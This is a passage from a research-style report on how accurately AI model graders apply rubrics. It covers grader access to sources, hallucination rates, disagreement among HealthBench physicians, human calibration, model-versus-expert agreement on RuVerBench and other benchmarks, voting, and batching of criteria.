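| Advice from a grader with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct report from a checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The grader's advice lowered the figure from 84% to 70%, while simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. With the advice, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken without it. The grader had wrongly reported more than half of the 331 as unmet, and the rest broke as side effects of other edits. In a separate test on 300 responses, each of two further rounds of advice made the results worse.

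But this grader lacked much more than a source, because it saw neither the user's instruction nor the constraints. Few developers would set up a grader that way. In a more realistic version, the grader saw the user's request without the constraints, as if the developer had put them in hidden instructions. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points when the models revised using the grader's advice, while it rose by 6 points on the same responses when they were only told to revise.

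On the factual questions, the test closest to ordinary fact-checking, the grader saw the question and lacked only the background text. Its advice lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the 74% the model reached when told only to revise. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the advice instead, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points without the text and rose by 16 with it. These results are good evidence for giving an adviser the source. The evidence that advice without the source is worse than no advice is much weaker for facts than for formatting. On arithmetic, telling the model only to revise was the worst option, apparently because the model abandoned correct answers.

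### Agreement with a source and truth

Most of these experiments measure whether an answer agrees with a particular text, so a false claim can pass if the text is wrong, as it can when a grader checks citations.

The gap between graders with and without sources may also be smaller for well-known facts. A grader can't recall a passage it hasn't seen, but its training data probably covered ambulances in Japan many times. Some of the models that Niwa and colleagues tested got a fair number of claims right from memory alone.

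A grader's memory can also make it less accurate. On HaluEval's factual questions, Gemini without the background text wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given the question, but only 20% when it was given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues think the question prompted Gemini to recall its own answer and use that as the standard. This isn't certain, because the instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions. Surprisingly, Gemini did fairly well without the question, which may be because the false answers in this dataset are worded differently from the true ones.

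### How often do current models guess?

A grader with gaps in its knowledge would be less of a problem if it recognised them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark for whether models do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions. Models can't use any tools, but they can decline to answer.

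Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are false.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
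| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28 October | 4% |

The October figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis. The Claude and GPT models ran at their maximum effort setting and the Gemini models at high. The current version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results aren't directly comparable with older ones.

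A model can answer more questions correctly than another model and also give more wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and 11% of the remaining questions wrongly, so its wrong answers made up about 5% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the benchmark, answered 79% correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of those it didn't get right.

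These figures are only indirect evidence about graders, because recalling an answer is a different task from judging someone else's. Seeing a false claim might help a model recall the right answer, or it might mislead it. But a grader often can't decline to answer, as a model taking this test can. If the only verdicts are "met" and "not met", even a model that would normally decline has to guess.

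*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a grader that first judges an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is too high, it searches the web and judges again with the evidence it finds. It can also withhold a verdict. This saves searches on easy cases, but it depends on the measured uncertainty predicting the grader's mistakes. If the grader has low uncertainty about an outdated maximum dose, it won't search for the current one.

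## How far do human experts agree with one another?

Model graders are usually checked against human labels, but experts often disagree, which limits any grader's measured performance. Suppose two physicians check 1,000 answers against a criterion and disagree on 225, which is about the rate in HealthBench. On those 225, a grader can match only one of the two physicians. Even if it matched both on the other 775, it would agree with only 1,775 of their 2,000 verdicts, or 88.75%.

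A third physician would probably do worse, matching 77.5% of the verdicts if every pair of physicians disagrees equally often. Agreement between experts is therefore a useful comparison, but a grader that reliably gives the most common verdict can exceed it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a small gap of this kind in 3,000 HealthBench verdicts. Measured against physicians, macro F1 was 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for other physicians. GPT-4.1 could score higher without knowing more medicine, since its verdicts may just be less idiosyncratic.

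### What the HealthBench physicians graded

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI search summaries with 3,474 rubrics, in which about 30% of the criteria described faults.

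The data on agreement are narrower. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The verdicts cover only 34 criteria, all general enough to apply to many conversations. Under one of them, quoted in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), an answer fails if it asks the user for more information. Three language models classed about 70% of the statements in the criteria as value judgments, though the models agreed only moderately with one another. We therefore can't use the share of cases on which physicians split, 22.5%, to estimate how often they would disagree about a factual question, such as whether an answer mentions antibiotics.

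Other researchers have questioned the criteria themselves. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria did not state their evidence. *Position* (2026) checked a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, using a language model for most of the checking, and found that clinical guidelines supported 881 of its 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. On the same benchmark, the main model used in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) flagged 29.6% of the criteria for combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. Such rates can depend heavily on which model does the flagging. The two results are compatible, because a criterion can be medically sound but hard to apply consistently.

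### Where the disagreement comes from

If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of the verdicts measures how much they differ from one another. Borgohain and Mariathas split this variance into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians mark more criteria as met than others do |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
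| Everything else | 81.8% | The particular answer, one physician's reading of it, and chance |

On average, physicians gave a "met" verdict about 76% of the time. A typical physician's rate differed from that average by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a typical criterion's rate differed from it by about 17.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to inconsistent judgment of particular cases. This goes too far, because some of it must reflect real differences between answers. If one answer warns of a danger and another doesn't, two physicians can give the answers different verdicts and agree completely with each other. The split rate gives a rough idea of how much of the variance is disagreement. For two graders, the variance within a case is half the rate at which they disagree, and the total variance is the share of "met" verdicts times the share of "not met" verdicts:

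$$\frac{0.225 / 2}{0.77 \times 0.23} \approx 0.64$$

Without the 2.4% for overall strictness, disagreement over particular cases still accounts for about 61% of the variance, by far the largest part. About 21% comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

This explains why removing unusually strict or lenient physicians had almost no effect on the split rate. When Borgohain and Mariathas deleted the verdicts of seven outliers, the rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. By a similar calculation, making all 186 physicians equally strict would lower it by only about 0.9 points. Two physicians can each mark 77% of criteria as met and still disagree often, because they are strict about different answers.

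A few badly written criteria weren't responsible for the disagreement, since the criterion being applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Disagreement rates did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A statistical model that used features such as the criterion's wording and the answer's length predicted which cases physicians would disagree on only slightly better than chance.

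No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary lapses. Lapses could matter a lot. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The kind of uncertainty a question contained did make a clear difference to agreement. Physicians had labelled some of the questions this way in a separate group process, which gave Borgohain and Mariathas 8,526 cases to compare.

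| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split (the ratio of splits to non-splits) by 2.55 and made the split rate 2.1 times as high. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a modest one.

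Physicians agree just as well when grading answers to questions that medicine can't settle, because they can agree that the answer should admit the evidence is unsettled. There is more room for disagreement when someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning any other medicines. One physician may think the answer should have asked about them, while another is satisfied with a general warning.

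This finding suggests adding the missing detail to the question or stating in the criterion what a good answer should do without it. The benefit may be small, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison was also between different questions, so a better test would be to add the detail to a randomly chosen half of a set of vague questions. Removing all the vague questions would be unwise, because real patients leave things out and a good medical chatbot has to cope with that.

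### Calibrating human graders

Researchers often try to reduce disagreement before they collect the labels they will use, a process called calibration. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, describes an unusually full version:

1. The researchers draft a guideline with anchor examples, which show what each mark looks like, and subject experts revise it.
2. Two people independently grade a pilot set. The researchers use their disagreements to improve the guideline and repeat the pilot until agreement is stable.
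3. The graders label the full dataset, and experts adjudicate, meaning that they decide the final label where the graders disagree.
4. Two new people grade 10% of the data.

A written guideline can fix ambiguous wording. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a rubric on pancreatic cancer. The original criterion was only a statement that high doses of vitamin C have no proven benefit against any kind of cancer. One model grader gave an answer no points because the answer didn't say this, and another gave the same answer all 10 because it didn't recommend the vitamin. The rewritten criterion requires the answer to "explicitly state" the point.

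But clarifying a criterion helps only if the new wording matches what the experts meant. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the five HealthBench criteria on which five model graders disagreed most, without showing it any human labels. The graders' agreement with physicians didn't improve, and their macro F1 fell by 0.023, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This was a weak test because the five criteria covered only 15% of the test items. Still, it makes sense to ask the people who wrote a criterion which reading they intended.

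A pilot can show whether one grader is consistently stricter than another and whether they interpret the rubric differently. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which grades AI advice on scales from 0 to 3, two people first scored the same 10 responses. They discussed every gap of two or more points and checked whether either of them was consistently too harsh or too lenient. Ten responses won't contain every difficulty, so graders will meet new ones during the main grading. Consistent harshness or leniency, which a pilot can help correct, also accounted for very little of the disagreement in HealthBench.

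Anchor examples fix the boundaries between marks, and *GANDR* (2026) shows why they are needed even when annotators agree closely. Two annotators scored 120 legal answers from 1 to 5 and agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, of 0.979. Yet both gave a 5 to every answer that the model grader had given a 4. The annotators evidently shared a standard for a 5 that differed from the one the model applied. An example of an answer that just misses a 5 would help, but adding annotators with the same standard would not.

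Having two people grade each answer independently reveals slips and shows how much graders disagree. The second grader must not see the first verdict, or the measured agreement will be too high. An adjudicator can then correct a slip or a misreading. If the graders disagree because their values differ, however, the adjudicator adds a third opinion and the final label hides the disagreement. *ShiJianBench* sensibly measures agreement before adjudication.

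Its two new graders test whether the written guideline is enough to produce agreement. People who discuss their pilot verdicts may develop a shared understanding that never gets into the guideline, and newcomers who have only the guideline would then disagree with them. Agreement was 0.90 for the logic of a response and 0.78 for its realism. Discussion can also lead a group to agree on the wrong verdict. To check for this, *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) compares seven annotators' labels with those of three experts before and after a calibration workshop.

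### Two studies of advice about cancer

PanCanBench has 282 real questions that patients and carers sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Oncology fellows, physicians training as cancer specialists, wrote its 3,130 criteria with some help from language models. The guidelines required complete sentences, yes-or-no verdicts, and criteria clear enough for an undergraduate preparing for medical school to apply.

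Zhao and colleagues had two fellows independently grade answers to 40 of the questions, using 424 criteria in total. The fellows' verdicts had a kappa of 0.518 and an F1 score of 0.855. If the F1 score is for "met" verdicts and the fellows were equally strict, these figures imply that each marked about 70% of the criteria as met and that they agreed on about 80%. Under the same assumptions, when one fellow marked a criterion as not met, the other agreed about two thirds of the time, compared with about half for the HealthBench physicians.

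The more specific criteria probably helped, but the answers may also have been easier to grade. They came from five models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to o3, and graders agree more easily on answers that differ widely in quality.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used records covering the whole course of treatment for 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which begins behind the nose. Two junior physicians and one with more than 20 years' experience graded 108 AI responses about 12 cases. They didn't know which model had written each response or what verdicts the model grader had given. On average, any two of the physicians gave the same verdict on 84.0% of criteria.

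Agreement was 77.6% on whether the AI had made the right decision and 77.9% on whether it had used the important evidence. It was lowest, at 69.3%, on whether the AI had correctly judged the patient's current state and whether there was enough evidence for a decision. This is plausible, since finding a scan result in a record is easier than deciding whether it justifies starting treatment.

The scale may explain part of the gap between these figures and the overall average, because these three categories allowed up to four verdicts: met, partly met, omitted or wrong. Physicians who agree that an answer falls short can still disagree on whether it is incomplete or wrong. The other two categories, on safety and unsupported claims, had only two verdicts, and the models usually did well on them, so physicians would agree more often by chance.

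### Facts, values and incompatible percentages

Agreement can be high even on a rubric that involves values, as it was in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour. Still, people might be expected to agree more about facts than about values, and to agree most when they judge a claim from a passage in front of them. The 94% agreement when people relabelled claims in JSFactCheckBench fits this pattern, as does *BLUEX v2* (2026), in which two reviewers graded answers to exam questions.

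| Source | What people graded | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | General criteria for medical answers | 77.5% | 0.36 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Specific criteria for cancer advice | about 80% (implied) | 0.52 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Undesirable behaviour by chatbots | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Criteria for exam answers | 94.5% | 0.82 |

These studies differ in method and sample size as well as subject. The *EUDAIMONIA* annotators judged whether a response was an example of one named fault, which may be easy to see even if people disagree about how bad it is. RuVerBench reported a kappa of 0.81 after discarding criteria that people couldn't mark reliably. The samples range from 90 comparisons in *EUDAIMONIA* to more than 29,000 cases in HealthBench.

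*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because the same people judged the same answers by different criteria. The correlation between its three human graders was 0.474 on task quality, which is relatively easy to verify. The paper's other figures imply a correlation of about 0.36 on each of two rubrics that are more subjective. So the graders agreed modestly more on the criterion that was easier to verify.

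Some published figures describe an average of several people's ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.996 for nine annotators, which is the reliability of their average. An average is more reliable than a single rating because individual errors partly cancel out. If one person's ratings have reliability $r$ and errors are independent, the average of $k$ people has reliability

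$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 as $r$, two physicians would have a reliability of 0.53 and nine would have 0.84. The individual physicians would still disagree just as often. (The nine annotators in that study also agreed very closely as individuals, so averaging wasn't the main reason for their high figure.)

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because two people who miss the same error still agree. When OpenAI checked its fact-checking grader, it found factual errors that people had missed.

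### Should disagreement be averaged away?

Averaging physicians' judgments makes sense if they disagree because of lapses, such as mistakes made when tired, since each lapse matters less in a larger panel. But if physicians have lasting differences over how cautious an answer should be, a larger panel only gives a better estimate of the majority's preference.

Averaging can also make a model grader look better than people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed a dataset in which nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of computer code were. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders. Alpha was 0.23 among the students and 0.28 between a language model, Mistral Large, and the students' median rating. The model seems to win, but it had the advantage of being compared with a median,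 which is steadier than one student's rating. When He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight, alpha was 0.40. (The model's shortfall against this fairer baseline was not statistically significant.)

Looking only at disputed items can also mislead. Choosing items because two people disagree on them guarantees that those two will agree poorly, which makes any other rater look good by comparison. On summaries of computer code where all three human raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the humans by 0.43. He and colleagues then put one human rater in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater appeared to win by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries.

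He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high, partial and low human agreement, with a fair human comparison for each group. A single average can hide a lot of disagreement. In another of their datasets, six people rated how well 400 short notes described changes to a program. Agreement (alpha) was a respectable 0.57 overall, but all six gave the same rating to only 8.5% of the notes.

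Borgohain and Mariathas would similarly keep every verdict for each case, so that a benchmark can distinguish a wrong verdict from one that a minority of physicians share. HealthBench has too few verdicts per case to do this well. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of its cases, so any disagreement in those cases is a tie, and there is no way to tell which physician is in the minority. Han and Kim left ties out when they tested model graders, which is a reasonable way to get clear labels but also removes many of the hardest cases.

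Grading every case with nine physicians would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to collect extra verdicts on a random sample of cases and have some physicians grade the same cases again a few weeks later. If they often changed their minds, averaging their verdicts would be reasonable. If they repeated their verdicts and still disagreed with one another, the benchmark should report the split. This matters most for safety criteria. HealthBench's physicians split in 25.8% of cases on emergency referrals. If three out of ten physicians think an answer should have sent someone to hospital but didn't, a developer needs to know, even if the majority was satisfied.

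## How closely do model graders match human experts?

The best model graders now apply clear criteria to research reports about as accurately as trained people do, but in other studies, models of similar strength agree with experts much less often. Part of the gap comes from disagreement among the experts themselves. HealthBench's physicians, for example, disagreed with one another too often for any grader to match them closely.

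### The most favourable result

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on RuVerBench, the benchmark built from their 500 hours of labelling. It has 1,615 verdicts on research reports and 843 on the work of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). The reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). For a coding agent, the grader reads a full record of the agent's messages and actions, which averages 49,400 tokens.

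The researchers gave a pilot test to four professional labelling teams for the reports and five for the coding records, and hired the most accurate team for each. The hired team and an internal group then labelled every criterion independently. Their agreement was the 90.4% mentioned earlier, and the researchers settled each disagreement by rechecking the evidence.

The table gives balanced accuracy against the final labels for six of the models and both human groups.

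| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |

The two human groups average 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding records, so the best model was level with people on the reports and about a point behind on the coding records. (The leading models date from spring 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.)

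The comparison slightly favours the human graders because the final labels came from their own verdicts. Each of the two groups could therefore lose points only where the other disagreed with it. If both groups made the same mistake, that mistake became the final label, and a model that avoided it lost a point.

On coding records, the average human score obscures a large difference between the two groups of graders. GPT-5.4 scored 3 points higher than the internal group but more than 5 points lower than the hired team. A developer who can afford well-chosen specialists would still get better verdicts from them than from GPT-5.4 on this kind of work.

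The rubrics in ResearchRubrics average about 26 criteria, so even a grader that gets 94.7% of verdicts right will make one or two mistakes on a typical report.

Accuracy also varied with the type of criterion. Across the 17 models that clearly beat guessing on the reports, average balanced accuracy was 93.8% for format, 90.4% for numbers, 88.8% for facts and 87.8% for logic. Checking whether a report contains a table is easy, but judging whether it explains why a policy failed requires interpreting the text. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format but only 86.4% on logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception among the leaders, with about 96% on both.

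The score for facts doesn't measure fact-checking, because the graders only decided whether the report contained what the criterion required.

### Accepting too little and demanding too much

Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts and found two main faults. Some graders accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. Others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain.

In one case of partial evidence, a criterion required a table row about a study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a finding on industry diversification. The row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B still marked the criterion as met, apparently because the row was there and looked informative. In another case, a criterion required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the report's stated time frame and missed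 older evidence further down.

Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake on a report about AI coding tools. The report met the criterion by describing a filter that catches suggestions matching public code, but Claude marked the criterion as not met because the report never called the filter a necessary safeguard.

A grader can also apply a general standard of good behaviour instead of the written criterion. One coding criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, but DeepSeek V4 Pro marked the criterion as met on the grounds that the user had written in English, which would usually be a sensible reason to reply in English.

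Each model's strictness depended on the type of task, so a developer can't correct for it by making the same adjustment for every task. GPT-5.4 was lenient on research reports but strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict on research reports and lenient on coding records.

Instructions don't reliably fix this either. When Peng and colleagues told six models to accept only explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. These figures are rough. The fifth of the benchmark used in the experiment probably included only about 30 unmet coding criteria, so one changed verdict can move a model's score by almost two points. Still, the results are a good reason to test a stricter instruction before adopting it.

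### Why other studies find less agreement

Sharma and colleagues found much more disagreement between models and experts than RuVerBench did on similar material. Nine experts judged 303 research reports, and three models judged the same reports. Tests on other kinds of answers also found more disagreement than RuVerBench did.

| Source | Graders | What they marked | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
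| Peng and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best of 18) | Research reports | Balanced accuracy 94.7% |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Research reports | Macro F1 0.72–0.76 |
| *Rubricon* | GPT-5 mini and three larger models | Answers to professional questions (ProfBench) | Kappa 0.56–0.58 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Gemini 3 Flash | Students' chemistry answers | Raw agreement 78–81% |

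These results are hard to compare by eye because they use different statistics, but RuVerBench's results can be converted. If a grader recognises met and unmet criteria equally well, the other statistics can be calculated from its balanced accuracy and the mix of met and unmet verdicts.

| RuVerBench material | Criteria met | Best balanced accuracy | Implied macro F1 | Implied kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
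| Research reports | 39% | 94.7% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Coding records | 83% | 89.4% | 0.84 | 0.68 |

On coding records, how accurate a grader looks depends heavily on the statistic used. The grader in this calculation has a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, but it would mark about 204 criteria as not met when 74 of them were actually met. More than a third of the faults it reported would be false alarms.

On research reports, the statistic hardly matters, so it can't explain the gap between 0.94 and the 0.72 to 0.76 that Sharma and colleagues found. Progress in AI doesn't explain much of it either. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model than GPT-5, in the same month as GPT-5, and it scored 88.9% on RuVerBench's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an even clearer case. It had the best score on those reports, with an implied kappa of 0.89, but its kappa with the ProfBench experts was only 0.58. (The instructions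 differed, and the settings may have too.)

The remaining differences that could explain the gap are in the criteria, the labels and the answers. RuVerBench took some of its criteria from ResearchRubrics and left out about 6% of its source criteria as faulty, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if the grader had matched the labels on just half of the removed criteria, putting them back would lower 95% agreement to about 92%.

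Label quality could matter more. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on about 22.5% of criteria, the rate expected if two people each gave the wrong verdict 13% of the time, independently. A grader that is right 95% of the time would match one such person's labels on only 83% of criteria. RuVerBench reduced this noise by labelling everything twice and rechecking the disagreements.

For borderline cases, RuVerBench instructed its human annotators to accept paraphrases and to mark a criterion as not met if any required part was missing, and it gave the model graders much the same instructions. Without a common rule, a careful expert and a careful model can disagree about whether a half-complete explanation is good enough without either making a mistake.

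The chemistry test suggests that such conventions matter. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human marks on 78.0% of criteria when given only the instructions, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. A much smaller and older language model reached 86.8% after training on marked answers from the same set of questions. It had probably learned what those markers accepted as meeting each criterion, which can't be worked out from the criteria alone.

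RuVerBench measures only how well a model applies a clear criterion under a shared rule. A developer whose rubrics are vaguer, or whose experts have never agreed on how to mark borderline answers, should expect a lower figure.

### What a third verdict level does

When Sharma and colleagues also let graders and experts mark a criterion as partly met, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good answers from bad ones.

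Some of the fall occurs because random guessing scores lower with three levels than with two. A grader that guesses at random, using each verdict as often as the experts do, has a macro F1 of 0.50 with two levels but 0.33 with three. If scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the middle of the range still falls substantially, from about 0.48 with two levels to about 0.32 with three.

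*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on students' short science answers. As the number of possible grades rose from two to five, the accuracy of an older model, Qwen 2.5 72B, dropped from 76% to 57%, and its kappa dropped from 0.51 to 0.34. The model often confused "correct" with "partially correct", and it gave partial credit to many answers that people had marked irrelevant.

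Adding a third level did not change the ranking in ResearchRubrics. Google's research system came first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third either way. Two levels therefore seem to be enough for comparing systems. With two levels, a half-met criterion earns nothing, but splitting it into separate criteria, as with the painkiller and its dose, restores the partial credit, and graders don't have to decide what "partly" means.

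### Consistent verdicts can be consistently wrong

*Rubricon* uses GPT-5 mini to apply its rubrics. It ran this grader eight times on the same material, and the verdicts matched from run to run on 97.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.943. These figures show that the grader is highly consistent, but they don't measure whether its verdicts are right.

The developers compared the grader with ProfBench's experts on more than 3,400 verdicts and found a kappa of 0.581 and an F1 score of 0.802. If about half the criteria were met, as the paper's other figures suggest, the grader agreed with the experts on roughly 79% of criteria. Its verdicts changed between runs less than 3% of the time, so most of its disagreements with the experts, on about 21% of criteria, would recur on every run.

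This limits the benefit of a common remedy, which is to run the grader several times and take the majority verdict. If a single run is right with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Voting across repeated runs of the grader raises accuracy to about 90% on a criterion that the grader gets right 80% of the time, but lowers it to about 10% on one that it gets right only 20% of the time. This is because voting makes the grader's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is correct.

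Peng and colleagues saw both effects on coding records. With nine votes, five of the six models they tested gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 3.6 points. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria. On those criteria, a single run gave the correct verdict 10.5% of the time, and five votes gave it 4.4% of the time.

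Even when a model grader gives an answer the same grade every time, that grade may not match the human one. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each student answer. With two possible grades, all ten runs agreed on 86% of answers, and 81% of those grades matched the human label. With five grades, all ten runs agreed on 54% of answers, and 64% of those grades matched. Sending the answers with split grades to a person for review improved accuracy on the rest by only about four or five percentage points.

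### Experts and other people

A model with a seemingly low kappa of 0.58 with experts may still agree with them more than an ordinary person would. *Rubricon* had non-experts re-mark 367 of the ProfBench criteria. Their kappa with the experts was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for the model on the same criteria. ProfBench covers fields such as finance and physics, where recognising that an answer has met a criterion can require professional knowledge.

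Some of the disagreement may also come from flaws in the rubrics. The same developers left ProfBench's chemistry questions out of their main experiments because they had found vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports a similar small comparison. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded 48 technical biology answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, came closer to the experts' scores than the assistants did. On the biology answers, its advantage was not statistically significant. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the assistants. These are pilot results, with only three people per task, but they agree with the ProfBench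 figures. Replacing a model with people who aren't experts in the task could easily make the grading worse.

### Changing the grader changes the score

Two graders can agree reasonably well with people and still score the same report quite differently. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two graders whose kappa of 0.53 was given earlier, marked reports by three research systems against 931 criteria. Gemini gave OpenAI's system an average score of 0.77, and Claude gave it 0.62.

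Both graders ranked Google's system first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, but Google's lead was statistically significant only when Claude graded. Disagreement was highest on criteria that called for critical analysis, at 27.9%, and about half that on criteria about listing items or going into depth. This resembles the gap between logic and format in RuVerBench.

Grader errors matter even more under an all-or-nothing rule. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on tasks such as answering questions about a large program. These questions have 10.5 criteria on average, and an answer passes only if the grader marks every one as satisfied. Suppose a grader marks a satisfied criterion correctly 95% of the time and makes its errors independently. A flawless answer with ten criteria would then pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Under a weighted average,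 the same answer would lose about 5% of its points on average.

Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true loss may be smaller. Raghavendra and colleagues also had three experts audit the criteria to remove invalid and ambiguous ones. They advise keeping the grader's version fixed and comparing only scores from the same grader. This makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the grader more accurate, and developers who switch to a better grader have to regrade old answers.

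### Should the grader see one criterion at a time?

Common advice is to send each criterion to the grader in a separate request, as the software by Rao and Callison-Burch does. They cite earlier studies as evidence that grading criteria together lets one verdict influence another. Separate verdicts also let a developer see which criteria the grader judges poorly.

Peng and colleagues tested putting several criteria into one request. With four criteria per request, the six models' scores on research reports changed little, by between −1.9 and +0.8 points, but with three, some models' scores fell by 5 or 6 points.

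On coding records, every model did worse with four or five criteria per request. GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two criteria and 35 with five, which would leave it no better than guessing. This is probably because the evidence in a coding record is scattered across dozens of steps, including failed attempts and later repairs, so a grader checking several criteria has to trace several histories at once.

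Some of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than poor judgment. A grader with several criteria has to return a correctly formatted list of verdicts, and the researchers assigned random verdicts to any reply they couldn't read, which would add to the loss if long records led to more malformed lists. The small sample also makes individual figures unreliable, but it can't plausibly explain losses of 20 or 30 points across several models.

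Dev and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They recommend giving the grader the whole rubric in one request, and found that more complicated methods usually did worse. They tested two ways of splitting the task on four expert-graded benchmarks:

- For school essays and for responses to harmful requests, a model broke the rubric into new, weighted subcriteria.
- For biology answers and for records of AI agents ordering DNA, the grader checked one item at a time, and a program added up the results.

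The table gives the average distance between the model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale, for two of the five models. Lower is better.

| Material | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, whole rubric | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
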